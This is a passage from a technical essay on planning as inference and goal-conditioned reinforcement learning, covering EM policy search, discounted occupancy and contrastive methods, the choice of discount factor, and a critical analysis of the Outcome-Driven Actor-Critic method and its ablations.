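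They search for the best policy with expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables. It alternates between inferring the hidden variables under the current parameters and using the result to improve the parameters. Here the policy is the parameter; the states, actions and length are the hidden variables; and r = 1 is treated as the data.

The inference step makes two passes. The forward pass computes αₜ(s), the probability of being in state s after t steps. The backward pass computes β(s), the probability of r = 1 from state s with a given number of steps left. Because β depends on the steps left rather than the time elapsed, the same β values are valid for every run length T, so one pair of passes covers all lengths. Multiplying α by β and summing over states gives the probability of success for a run whose length is the steps taken plus the steps left. The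 passes can stop once longer runs would add almost nothing.

The policy update multiplies each action's old probability by the chance of success after taking it:

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × p(r = 1 | s, a; old π)

This is the same conditioning as before, except that the result becomes the action prior for the next round. In the two-room example, the probability of going left falls to 38% in the first round, but the robot also learns to take the correct door. From then on, left always succeeds and right succeeds 80% of the time, so the odds of going left rise by a quarter in each round. Left becomes more likely than right in the fourth round, and its probability reaches 98% after 20. Toussaint and Storkey also give a greedy update, which picks the action with the highest chance of success and finds the best policy in two rounds.

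In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble that succeeds more often, repeated expectation-maximisation steps also move the probability of choosing the gamble towards 100%, which is correct if success is a real event. The inference step still assumes some luck, but the update changes only the policy and uses chances of success computed with the true dynamics. It increases the logarithm of the average probability of success, so a policy that sometimes fails does not receive an infinite penalty.

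Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues accept the method as exact but prefer to call it "planning as learning", because it adjusts the model's parameters instead of drawing inferences in a fixed model. In an ordinary problem where the agent can see the state, the greedy version makes the same policy changes as the much older policy iteration algorithm. The reformulation adds the option of approximate inference when exact calculation takes too much computation, and a way to handle more complicated agents.

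Toussaint and Storkey tested the greedy version on a 100 × 100 maze with walls that trap the agent and moves that become random with probability 0.2. They did not discount, and gave equal probability to all lengths up to a large limit. After five updates, the policy matched the policies from two standard algorithms in every state the agent had a significant chance of visiting. It also needed far fewer evaluations of the dynamics, because the forward pass showed which states the agent could not reach in time. They warned against overstating this advantage, since the standard algorithms could use a similar trick.

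In a smaller maze from the report by Toussaint and colleagues, an agent can take a short passage between dangerous walls, a longer route through a narrow doorway, or a safe route that is longer still. A random walk reached the goal with probability 0.000015, and successive updates raised this to 0.17, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.61. The report also extends the method to agents with limited sight and a small memory. One simulated robot, which could sense only the walls next to it, learned to follow corridors by reflex and used three memory states to turn left, right, right and left at successive junctions.

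### One variable, two readings

In these mazes, r = 1 when the agent has reached its goal, and both papers report the probability of r = 1 as the probability of reaching the goal. So r = 1 is a success event, and someone could check for it by running the policy and seeing whether the agent is at the goal at times drawn from the time prior.

However, Toussaint and Storkey also present their method as one for arbitrary reward functions, which is possible because a yes/no variable can have any expected value between 0 and 1. For rewards outside that range, Toussaint and colleagues use the same linear rescaling as Cooper, but apply it to one step instead of the whole problem. Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot a rescaled reward of 0.4 for being in the hall. Then r = 1 with probability 0.4 whenever a run ends there, but a camera in the hall would record no event that corresponds to r =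 1. The variable is now invented, although the equations and the algorithm stay the same.

The two readings can coincide. Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of −1 for each step it spends away from its dock and 0 once it is there. These rewards become probabilities of 0 and 1, so r = 1 exactly when the robot is at the dock. A designer who started with this penalty would give the algorithm the same numbers as one who started with the goal of reaching the dock.

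Some examples could be read either way. In one, an agent moves towards a target like a golfer. Stronger strokes are less accurate, and the agent learns to hit hard at first and then make smaller, more precise strokes. Toussaint and colleagues define success by a bell curve around the target, so that stopping 0.01 away in the direction where the curve is narrower is 61% as likely to count as success as stopping on the target. The algorithm works the same way whether the curve describes how often balls drop into a real hole from a given distance or is a convenient way to reward precision.

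Leaving out the exponential changes the probabilities for a real event. With a deadline of at least 10 steps, conditioning on arrival gave the robot's long route a probability of 60%. If arrival instead earns a reward of 1, which an optimality variable exponentiates at a temperature of 1, the routes' weights are 0.9e + 0.1 and 0.6e + 0.4, and the long route gets 56%. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses this kind of one-step problem to argue against optimality variables and "fictitious observations". Tolpin infers the policy itself and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected reward, which gives the long route 57%. Only the 60% comes from the arrival frequencies and the action prior alone.

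The time prior also has two readings. Toussaint and colleagues compare it to an old interpretation of discounting, in which the agent dies with probability 1 − γ after each step. If the robot's battery really fails with that probability, then γ is a property of the battery. The chance that the robot is at its dock when the battery fails is 0.9 × γ¹⁰ by the long route and 0.6 × γ² by the short one. The long route is better if γ is above about 0.951, which engineers can check from battery records.

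Usually, though, nothing ends the run at a random time, and the designer picks γ to express how much delay matters. Toussaint and colleagues suggest using the time prior this way. After finding that a maze has longer but safer routes, one could choose a new prior that favours them. *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (Baioumy, Lacerda and colleagues, 2021) later applied inference to problems whose length nobody knows in advance. For the robot with a sound battery, a γ of 0.94 selects the short route and 0.96 the long one, and nobody could tell from a record of its arrivals that either value was wrong.

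## Reaching a goal at no fixed time: inference over discounted future states

Toussaint and Storkey's mixture of run lengths gives the probability of a single event, r = 1, and the planner needs a model of the dynamics to compute it. We can instead keep the random run length and drop r. If the agent acts until a time drawn from the geometric prior over times, the distribution of its state at that time is the discounted future-state occupancy. The agent can estimate this distribution for every possible goal at once from records of its own movements, without a reward or a model of the dynamics.

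### The state at a random time

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then follows a policy π. Its occupancy at a goal state g is

occupancy(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × p(the agent is at g after t steps | s, a; π)

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ are the time prior and add up to 1, so the result is an ordinary probability: the chance that the agent is at g when the random time comes. A policy that maximises occupancy at g maximises that chance.

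A geometric distribution has no memory: however long the run has lasted, the remaining time has the same distribution. This gives a recursive equation,

occupancy(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [s = g] + γ × the average of occupancy(g | s′, a′)

in which [s = g] is 1 if the agent is already at the goal and 0 otherwise. The average runs over next states from the true dynamics and next actions from the policy, so maximising occupancy involves no assumed luck.

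For the robot with two routes, the occupancies at the dock are the chances from the failing-battery example, 0.9 × γ¹⁰ for the long route and 0.6 × γ² for the short one. With γ = 0.99, these are 0.814 and 0.588. If the routes had equal prior probabilities, conditioning on being at the dock would give the long route a probability of 58%. The methods below maximise occupancy instead, so they would always take the long route, whatever the action prior.

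Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that occupancy is also an expected discounted reward. The reward at each step is 1 − γ times the probability of being at g on the next step. They use this reward to analyse their algorithm, which never computes it. These methods therefore have a reward, but g, γ and the dynamics determine it completely.

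### Sorting real futures from random states

Estimating a distribution over states directly can be hard, especially when the states are camera images. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, turn the problem into classification. Take a state and action from the records, draw a time from the time prior, and look up the state that many steps later in the same run. Label this example "future". Then pair the same state and action with a state drawn at random from all the records, and label that example "random". With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives "future" the probability

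C = occupancy(g | s, a) / (occupancy(g | s, a) + p(g))

where p(g) is the marginal, the overall share of g among the randomly drawn states. The odds are then

C / (1 − C) = occupancy(g | s, a) / p(g)

The marginal is the same for every action, so the action with the highest odds also has the highest occupancy. If 5% of the random states are at the dock, the odds for the two routes are 16.3 and 11.8, which correspond to classifier probabilities of 94.2% and 92.2%. The agent can compare the routes without knowing the 5% figure.

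These probabilities can be wrong, unlike the probability that a step is "optimal". We can look up whether a state came later in the same run, so we can check whether 94% of the examples assigned a probability of 94% were actual future states.

Looking up what happened later works only for the policy that produced the records. To predict where a new policy would go, C-learning uses the recursive equation, counting time from the next state. In every state other than the goal, this divides each action's score by γ, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The actual next state counts as a "future" example with weight 1 − γ. A random state counts as "random" with weight 1 and also as "future" with weight γ × w, where w is the classifier's odds for that state one step later, under the new policy. The classifier therefore learns partly from its own predictions, as most value-learning algorithms do.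 In problems with finitely many states and actions, the method provably converges to the best goal-reaching policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared C-learning with Q-learning, the standard way to learn values from rewards. They trained Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, which treats the state an old attempt reached as if it had been the goal. In a small continuous maze with known occupancies, Q-learning's prediction error was more than three times C-learning's when the data came from the policy being evaluated. When the data came from another policy, C-learning's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's. Q-learning's predictions, read as probabilities, consistently added up to less than 1.

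Q-learning still worked despite that flaw. It did best when a large share of its training goals were random, which is also when its predictions fell furthest short of 1. On simulated robot tasks, C-learning matched the best Q-learning variants on the easier problems and clearly beat them on manipulating objects, where it learned to regrasp. Good goal-reaching is therefore weak evidence that an agent's probabilities are right, and checking them requires a separate test like the one in the maze.

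### Contrastive learning at scale

The 2022 method simplifies this further. One neural network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the goal. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the logarithm of the odds. Training raises this sum for real futures and lowers it for random states. This is contrastive learning, which researchers had mostly used to find useful representations of images and text. The simplest version learns from the states that actually came later, without using its own predictions.

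The simplification changes which event the probability describes. C-learning estimates how likely the agent is to be at g when it is trying to reach g. Contrastive learning pools runs in which the agent was pursuing different goals, and estimates how likely it is to be at g under that mixture. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy still improves if they discard runs whose probability depends too much on the goal. They left this filter out of their main experiments because they found it could make performance worse. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also uses a mixture, defining occupancy over all the runs in memory, which come from a history of policies.

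In one of the 2022 experiments, a robot arm had to move an object from one bin to another, with no demonstrations and no reward for partial progress. Only the contrastive method solved this task when given the positions of the arm and object. When given images, it succeeded less than half the time, but the other methods made no progress. The experiments also tested learning from fixed recordings, using a simulated four-legged "ant" in mazes. In the largest maze, with two sets of recordings, the contrastive method reached the goal in 48.6% and 54.1% of attempts, compared with 39.6% and 47.5% for the best competing method.

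*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) increased the depth of the method's networks from the usual four layers to 64 and in some cases 1,024. Performance rose by a factor of 2 to 5 on manipulation tasks, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The deep version beat the other goal-reaching methods on 8 of 10 tasks. In one maze, the four-layer network seemed to rate positions by straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the corridors. Greater depth helped little, if at all, when the agent learned from fixed recordings. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) extends the method from single actions to short sequences of actions.

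*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent that learned to build towers of up to eight simulated cubes, and of five when it had to use a gripper, without rewards, demonstrations or earlier data. Two well-known exploration methods found no successful states in a billion steps, and none of the five goal-reaching methods in the comparison stacked five cubes with the gripper.

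Their agent plans through intermediate states, or waypoints, and assumes a separate geometric waiting time for each leg of the plan. A plan with three waypoints has four legs, so it allows four times as long on average as going straight to the goal. The agent chooses the number of waypoints for each goal by how well the learned representations fit together, so in effect it uses a longer time prior when the goal is far away. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

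### Goals that nobody hits exactly

Reaching a dock is easy to treat as an event when the map represents the dock as a single state. A real robot's position is continuous, however, and if its movements are at all random, the probability of stopping at exactly the right point is zero. Rudner and colleagues point out that a reward for exactly matching the goal is then almost surely zero as well. Consistent with this, Q-learning without relabelling learned a value of 0 for every action in the continuous maze.

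This leaves a density, the probability per unit of length, area or volume around a point. A density can exceed 1, so it isn't the probability of an event. If a robot's position is spread evenly over half a metre, for example, its density is 2 per metre throughout that range. Recovering an event requires choosing a tolerance, such as "within 5 millimetres of the goal". The event's probability is the density integrated over that region.

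The tolerance can change which action is best. Suppose one docking manoeuvre stops within 1 mm of the centre of the charging contacts 30% of the time and otherwise misses by several centimetres. Another takes just as long and always stops within 10 mm. Within those ranges, the stopping positions are evenly spread. The densities at the centre are then 0.15 and 0.05 per millimetre, so maximising density means choosing the first manoeuvre. But with a tolerance of 5 mm, the first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 50%. The better choice changes from the first to the second at a tolerance of 3 mm.

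An engineer can measure how far off-centre the robot can be and still charge, and docking within that tolerance is a success event. When no such fact determines the tolerance, it reflects how much the designer values precision. Maximising the density avoids choosing a number, but it amounts to choosing a tolerance close to zero.

The classifier needs no change to handle densities, because its odds are a ratio of two densities and the units cancel. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead model the density itself with a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a bell curve into a complicated distribution whose density can be computed at every point. They train it on states looked up at geometrically distributed times. Because these estimates are very noisy for goals hundreds of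 steps away, they combine the flow with ordinary value learning. Both methods tend to give estimates that are too low for distant goals, so they use the larger of the two.

Schroecker and Isbell mainly aim to remove a bias in hindsight relabelling. In a small example, an agent walks along a cliff, and random disturbances can push it over. When a run ends at the bottom of the cliff, relabelling gives it a new goal, so the agent learns about its true goal only from runs that reached it. Schroecker and Isbell show that this is equivalent to making the dynamics more likely to lead to the goal. The agent therefore assumes good luck, as it does under exact conditioning, and walks too close to the edge. A density model avoids this error because it also includes the runs that fell, whose future states lie elsewhere and so lower the density at the goal.

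In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push an object to a target. An ordinary learner without relabelling succeeded but needed about twice as much data. The researchers suspected that the target area was too large, so they shrank it by a factor of 100. The ordinary learner then failed, while hindsight relabelling and the density model did about equally well. In a sliding task with random disturbances, relabelling converged to a noticeably worse policy than the density model.

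Density models seem to suit goals with few dimensions. In the 2022 comparison, a density model did best when the goal was only a position on the floor of a maze, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that such models performed poorly with higher-dimensional goals. The more recent *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) trains a generative model of occupancy with the recursive equation and uses it to estimate how far away in time a goal is. It then turns this estimate into an extra reward, which serves only to speed up learning and leaves the best goal-reaching policy unchanged.

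### Being there and having been there

Occupancy depends on where the agent is at the random time, so only passing through the goal earns very little. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the objective as going to the goal and staying there. This suits a robot that needs to charge, but a courier dropping off a parcel only needs to arrive once.

The alternative is the first-arrival value, the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the agent first reaches g (and γᵀ counts as zero if it never does). This is also the probability of a real event, that the agent has reached g at least once by the random time. Suppose one policy reaches the goal at step 5, stays for only that step and never returns, while another arrives at step 20 and stays. With γ at 0.99, the two measures rank these policies in opposite orders, since their first-arrival values are 0.951 and 0.818 and their occupancies are 0.0095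 and 0.818.

A simple relation connects the two. An agent cannot visit g before it first arrives, and from then on its visits follow the same distribution as if it had started there. Hence

occupancy of g from s = first-arrival value from s × occupancy of g from g

which *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) proves for random walks. For a fixed policy and goal, dividing by the last factor converts one measure into the other. At the dock this factor is 1, because the robot stays, so both measures give the two routes the same scores.

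*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last, to learn the arrival time. For each step, it estimates the probability that the agent arrives then, given that it has not arrived earlier. Failed attempts are also useful data, because they show that arrival would have taken longer than the attempt lasted.

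*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) predicts both the arrival time and the time spent near the goal, and trains the policy on a weighted sum of the two. The weight on time near the goal is the fraction of training examples in which the run ended early, for example because the robot fell. On seven standard movement and maze tasks, the method typically matched the final performance of the best of three rivals, which included deep contrastive learning, with less than a third of the training. In a realistic simulation of a four-legged robot, it was the only method that learned to stay at the commanded position.

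The strongest recent result for agents that have only fixed recordings uses first arrival. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use the fact that values multiply along a route. If a waypoint is 10 steps away and the goal is another 20, the value is γ¹⁰ × γ²⁰. Their method learns short stretches first and then combines them in pairs, so a route of 1,000 steps needs about ten rounds. On the five hardest long tasks in the OGBench benchmark, it succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the best earlier method and 17% for contrastive learning.

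The gap probably comes more from this way of combining values than from the choice between arriving and staying, which the comparison does not isolate. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics, and Jeon and Lee acknowledge that the multiplication generally fails when outcomes are random. We can therefore conclude little from the result about tasks like the two routes, where the robot can fail to arrive.

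### How γ trades speed against reliability

Either measure still needs a value of γ. For the robot's two routes, the scores are as follows.

| γ | Average time of the check | Long route (0.9 at step 10) | Short route (0.6 at step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | step 9 | 0.314 | 0.486 |
| 0.95 | step 19 | 0.539 | 0.542 |
| 0.99 | step 99 | 0.814 | 0.588 |

The long route takes eight more steps and is 1.5 times as reliable. An eight-step delay is worth accepting if the slower route is at least 1/γ⁸ times as reliable. That ratio is 1.08 when γ is 0.99 and 2.3 when γ is 0.9. It equals 1.5 when γ is about 0.951, so the long route is preferred above that value and the short route below it. Two designers can agree that the robot should reach its dock, use the same records and have perfectly accurate classifiers, and still send it by different routes because they chose different values of γ. *Optimization,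 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) accordingly treats γ as part of the objective.

A defender of success events can reply that γ is sometimes a measurable property of the environment, as when the robot's battery fails at random. Suppose the battery failed 30 times in 1,000 logged steps of driving. The failure rate is then about 3% per step and γ is about 0.97, which favors the long route. Given sampling error, the rate could plausibly be between 2% and 4%, and the long route is better throughout that range. A designer who preferred the short route because they took γ to be 0.9 would be wrong about how often the battery fails.

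This reply is correct for failures that are equally likely at every step. A real deadline also determines the time prior, but usually not through γ. If someone unplugs the dock at step 12, the long route succeeds 90% of the time and the short one 60%. A geometric time prior with a mean of 12 steps has a γ of 0.923 and gives the long route a score of 0.404 and the short one 0.511, so the short route wrongly ranks first. The deadline instead puts all the prior's weight on one step, and a task with a fixed end needs no discounting.

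Setting γ very close to 1 doesn't avoid the choice, because it puts reliability before any amount of delay. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies tasks in which a checker marks the final result as right or wrong. With a finite set of policies, one policy is optimal for every γ above some threshold, and it is a shortest-path policy. For the two routes, the threshold is 0.951. With γ above about 0.99999, the robot would take a route of 1,000 steps over one of 10 steps to raise its chance of arriving from 90% to 91%. Few owners would want that, and the event "at the dock" doesn't require it.

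In most of the experiments above, nothing ends the run at a geometric time. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the occupancy as what one would see after "(hypothetically)" stopping at random. Anyone could run the test by drawing a time and checking where the robot is, but the designer has set the odds of the draw, as with Russo's coin. Practical considerations also influence the choice of odds. Schroecker and Isbell have to limit how far ahead their density model predicts because distant goals make learning noisy. Bohlinger and Peters illustrate their method with a γ of 0.999, whose horizon of about 1,000 steps matches the window in which they look for arrivals.

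They also use time to express preferences that a goal state doesn't cover, such as that a robot should move smoothly and save energy. They give each step a cost, multiply it by a weight λ and add the result to the step's duration. If λ is 1, a jerky step with a cost of 0.5 counts as 1.5 steps. The robot then prefers smooth routes because they appear shorter. The arrival is still a real event, but its time now includes a penalty that the designer chose.

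## Deriving a reward from a desired outcome

A robot almost never reaches a continuous goal exactly, so designers usually write a reward by hand that grows as the robot gets closer. To avoid this step, Rudner and colleagues derive the reward from an inference problem. The designer specifies only a variable and the value it should take, for example that the robot's position at the end of the run should be g.

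Other goal-reaching work still starts from a reward. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) uses a hand-chosen reward of −1 for each step an agent is not at its goal and builds an optimality variable from that reward, so each extra step divides a trajectory's weight by e.

### Arriving at a known time

Suppose the robot must be in state g at step T. Before conditioning, the probability of a trajectory that ends at g is

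p(τ, g) = [product of p(a | s) over all steps] × [product of p(s′ | s, a) over all moves but the last] × p(g | s, a) at the last step

Variational control again searches only among distributions with the true dynamics. The last move needs no factor in them because we already know where it ends, so every transition cancels except p(g | s, a), which leaves this to maximise:

the average of log p(g | s, a) at the last step, minus the KL divergence of the policy from the action prior, summed over the steps.

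This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives no reward until its last action, when it receives log p(g | s, a), and it is penalized throughout for departing from the action prior. The reward is a property of the environment, so nobody had to choose it. The agent can estimate it by fitting a model, which only has to predict the next state because the agent doesn't use it to simulate whole runs.

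The logarithm brings back the unwanted caution of variational control, except for the final move, because p(g | s, a) already averages over what might happen there. Suppose the robot with two routes to its dock has a deadline of step 10, and the long route's only risk is a 10% chance that its last move fails. That route scores log 0.9, or −0.11. By step 9, a robot on the short route is either at the dock or lost for good. A 40% chance of being lost therefore gives the whole short route a score of minus infinity, and the long route would score higher even if its last move worked only one time in a hundred.

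With continuous positions, the score stays finite as long as every possible next state has some density under the model. Under a Gaussian (bell curve) model, for instance, log p(g | s, a) falls with the square of the distance between g and the predicted next state. Rudner and colleagues point out that the objective is convex, and so easier to optimise, if the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise.

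### Learning when to arrive

Often nobody knows or cares at which step the robot arrives. Rudner and colleagues therefore put a time prior on the arrival step, which in their experiments is geometric with γ = 0.99. They also let the agent learn its own distribution over arrival times. Let c be the learned probability that the run continues past the current step, given that it has lasted this long. The objective then satisfies a new Bellman equation:

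Q(s, a) = (1 − c) × log p(g | s, a) + c × the average of V(s′) − KL(c from γ)

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the policy − KL(policy from action prior)

KL(c from γ) is the divergence between two biased coins, one that continues with probability c and one that continues with probability γ. The reward consists of the first and last terms of Q, and c takes the place of the discount factor. Since c can differ from state to state, so can the discount. Its best value is given by

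log(c / (1 − c)) = log(γ / (1 − γ)) + the average of V(s′) − log p(g | s, a)

If stopping now and carrying on look equally good, c is 0.99. It falls to 0.5 if stopping now looks better by 4.6, and to 0.08 if it looks better by 7. When c is 0.08, the agent relies mostly on the immediate reward and hardly at all on its estimate of the future.

Putting the best c back into the equation gives

Q(s, a) = log[(1 − γ) × p(g | s, a) + γ × exp(the average of V(s′))]

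If nothing is random and we ignore the penalty for departing from the action prior, exp(Q) follows the same recursion as discounted occupancy counted from the next state. Learning the arrival time therefore averages probabilities over possible times, while fixing c at 0.99 averages their logarithms.

The difference can be large. Suppose a robot whose moves never fail reaches its dock at step 10 and stays there. While it travels, its model gives a probability of 0.0001 to an impossible jump straight to the dock. With c fixed at 0.99, the run scores −0.80, and with the best c it scores −0.09. If the model gave the jump a probability of 0.00000001, the first score would fall to −1.59 and the second would stay at −0.09. With a fixed time distribution, the score depends heavily on the probability the model gives to jumps that never happen.

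Randomness along the way is still a problem, because the average of V(s′) is an average of logarithms. If the robot can get permanently lost halfway, the score is minus infinity even with an exact model. Rudner and colleagues prove that alternately improving the policy and the time distribution converges to the best pair, but the proof assumes a finite set of actions and an environment without such dead ends.

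The learned distribution describes when a run would end, assuming it ends at the goal. This means 1 − c is not a forecast that the robot is about to arrive, and a record of arrivals could not be used to check it. In an example run, a simulated four-legged "ant" fell over and could not get up. A forecast of arrival should have dropped to almost zero, but c decreased, so the nominal probability of arriving at that step rose. This happened because, once the ant has fallen, waiting only makes it less plausible that the run will end at the goal. Rudner and colleagues accordingly describe c as a discount that ends the episode when the agent can no longer recover.

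### The algorithm and its tests

Outcome-Driven Actor-Critic (ODAC) trains one neural network to choose actions, another to estimate Q, and a third to model the dynamics. The agent acts, stores the resulting transitions, and samples old ones from memory. For each sampled transition, ODAC evaluates the dynamics model at the goal to get log p(g | s, a), estimates c from one sampled next step, and updates Q. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q and fits the dynamics model to the stored transitions. It also relabels many of the stored transitions with goals that the agent reached later in the same run.

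ODAC's code departs from the derivation. It caps c at 0.99 because values of 1 can make training unstable. The discount can therefore shorten the agent's horizon but never lengthen it, and in the docking example the cap would bring the score back to −0.80. The code also divides rewards by a running average of their largest size and adjusts the weight on the policy's entropy during training, although the derivation fixes the balance between reward and entropy.

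Rudner and colleagues tested ODAC on six simulated tasks:

- A point has to move around a box to the other side of a small arena.
- The ant has to reach a place 5 metres away and take up a given pose.
- Two robot arms, a Sawyer and a Fetch, each have to push an object to a target.
- The Sawyer arm also has to turn a faucet and close a window.

In each task, the agent trained to reach a single distant goal, which makes exploration hard. The measure was the remaining distance to the goal at the end of an episode, divided by the distance at the start of training and averaged over four runs with different random seeds.

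The comparison included four other methods. One used hindsight relabelling with a sparse reward that changes only close to the goal. Another was Schroecker and Isbell's density estimator. A third learned a discriminator, a classifier that matches states to goals, and used its log-likelihood as the reward. The fourth was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with a hand-made reward. This was the benchmark's own reward for the faucet and window tasks, and the straight-line distance to the goal for the rest.

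ODAC learned faster than all of them on every task, except that training with the hand-made reward was slightly faster at first on the box task. ODAC usually finished closer to the goal. Rudner and colleagues' project website also shows a policy trained with sparse rewards that never learns to push the object to its target, while ODAC's policy does.

Part of this lead came from the difficulty of exploration. When the Fetch agent practised on goals drawn from all reachable goals, the density estimator did about as well as ODAC. ODAC also fell well short of the goal in the Sawyer pushing task, where 35% of the initial distance remained.

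### What happened without the learned dynamics

The most informative experiment removed parts of the method. One variant replaced the learned dynamics with a Laplace distribution of fixed width, centred on the previous state. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, so under this model the robot will probably stay where it is, whatever it does. Another variant fixed c at 0.99, and a third made both changes. The table gives the final distance as a percentage of the initial distance, averaged over the four runs.

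| Task | Full ODAC | Fixed dynamics | Fixed time distribution | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ant | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Sawyer push | 35 | 34 | 37 | 38 |
| Fetch push | 19 | 15 | 53 | 66 |
| Window | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Faucet | 13 | 15 | 37 | 38 |

Discarding the learned dynamics hardly changed the results. The ant did slightly worse, and the other differences are within the noise of four runs (for the Fetch arm, the standard errors were 6 with the learned dynamics and 3 without). Holding the time distribution fixed roughly tripled the remaining distance for the Fetch arm and the faucet. It hurt the ant's results comparatively little, although the paper uses a falling ant to illustrate why a variable discount should help. Since the cap only allows c to fall, the benefit on the Fetch and faucet tasks must come from shortening the horizon in some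 states, but the experiment doesn't identify which.

Rudner and colleagues conclude that ODAC is not sensitive to the accuracy of its dynamics model. A further comparison supports them. They gave the same kind of model to a method that also used it to plan one step ahead. On five of the six tasks, that method finished about as far from the goal as it had started, or farther, with scores between 96 and 116. ODAC scored between 4.4 and 58 on those tasks. A model can evidently be too poor for planning and still supply a useful reward. (ODAC's own scores moved a good deal between the two experiments, from 9 to 33 for the ant and from 35 to 58 for Sawyer pushing, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.)

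### Where the distance comes from

The formula for the Laplace density suggests a less flattering explanation. In one dimension, with centre m and width b,

log p(g) = −|g − m| / b − log(2b)

The last term is a constant. The other term is the negative distance from the centre to the goal, divided by the width b. If the centre is the robot's previous position, then log p(g | s, a) is a reward for being close to the goal. With several coordinates, the distances are added together. This is very close to the reward that designers write by hand, with b acting as a temperature.

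When c is also fixed at 0.99, the extra KL term vanishes, and the "both fixed" column corresponds to ordinary discounted reinforcement learning with a distance reward. This matched the full method on the box task and came close on the window and Sawyer pushing tasks. On this reading, the reward still worked without the learned dynamics because most of it came from the choice of density.

The ablation also changed less than it appears to. The main text describes a network that learns both the centre and the width of the Laplace distribution, but for the ant and Sawyer tasks the appendix gives a formula with the width fixed at 0.00001. On those tasks, the full method and the fixed-dynamics variant both used a Laplace density of fixed width, and differed in whether they centred it on the predicted next state or the previous state. The two states are close together. In the Sawyer pushing task,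 the hand moves at most 3 cm in each direction per step, while the puck's target is 30 cm to the side of where the hand starts. The experiment shows that ODAC tolerates an error of about one step's movement, which is much weaker than showing that it tolerates a wrong model.

Most of the reward also comes from a part of the model that no data can correct. When the puck is 30 cm from its target, log p(g | s, a) is the log-density of a 30 cm jump in a single step. The robot never makes such a jump, so its data can improve the model's centre but not how the density falls off at that distance. With a width of 0.00001 and positions in metres, the log-density there is tens of thousands below its peak. In a nearly deterministic simulator, a perfect model would give the jump zero density, and the reward would be minus infinity almost everywhere. The agent gets useful guidance only because the model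 wrongly gives impossible jumps a nonzero density that falls with distance.

Rudner and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that a more expressive dynamics model could tighten the bound behind their objective without producing a better policy, if its log-density doesn't also have a helpful shape. The need for accuracy follows from the event that the designer named, but the need for a helpful shape doesn't.

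The shape of the density can decide which route the robot should take. Suppose the robot has to be at its dock at step 20, well after either route would have got it there. The long route succeeds 90% of the time and leaves the robot 3 metres away when it fails. The short route succeeds 60% of the time and leaves it 1 metre away when it fails. With a Laplace density centred on the robot's position, the score depends on the average distance from the dock, which is 0.3 metres for the long route and 0.4 for the short one, so the robot should take the long route. With a Gaussian density, the score depends on the average *squared* distance, which is 0.9 for the long route and 0.4 for the short one, so the robot should take the short route. Switching from one density to the other would therefore change the robot's preferences, though an engineer might think of it as a technical detail of the model.

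The choice of outcome can also guide the robot. In the faucet and window tasks, the desired state included positions for both the object and the robot's hand, and Rudner and colleagues set the hand's position to the starting position of the faucet or window handle. A distance reward for that outcome encourages the robot to bring its hand to the thing it has to move. A designer might well have included the same sensible hint in a hand-made reward.

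The density reading is probably the better account of the ablation, but it does not explain everything.

 

Rudner and colleagues tested a version of the method on a small grid without using any notion of distance. The model began by giving every cell the same probability of coming next, then moved 1% of the way towards the true dynamics at each iteration. All cells more than one move from the goal therefore had the same estimated chance of reaching it in one step. The derived reward still differed among those cells, and the differences can only have come from the learned time distribution. The agent solved the task within 100 iterations. The time distribution can therefore produce guidance that nobody put in by hand. On the robot tasks, removing it did more harm than removing any other part.

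The approach can also be defended on practical grounds. The designers did not have to write a new reward for each robot, and using the distance that comes with a standard density takes less work than tuning one to a particular faucet.

A model can also learn its widths from data, so that the environment helps to determine the reward. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) does this with a density over goals given the current state, rather than over next states. If that density is a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the state, the objective is the usual squared-distance reward, up to a constant. The paper also lets the agent learn a separate width for each coordinate, and tests this on a point that random gusts push about in one direction. The learned width was 0.368 for the calm direction and 1.648 for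 the windy one. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent reached its goal in a calm direction sooner than with equal widths.

According to Choi and colleagues, these widths act as weights in the reward, so an error in the calm direction counts about 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the windy one. Nobody chose that ratio, though it does reflect which direction the environment lets the agent control. But if the dock's charging contacts require precision in the windy direction, errors there matter most, and the learned reward gives them the least weight.

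## Learning what success looks like: event queries and success classifiers

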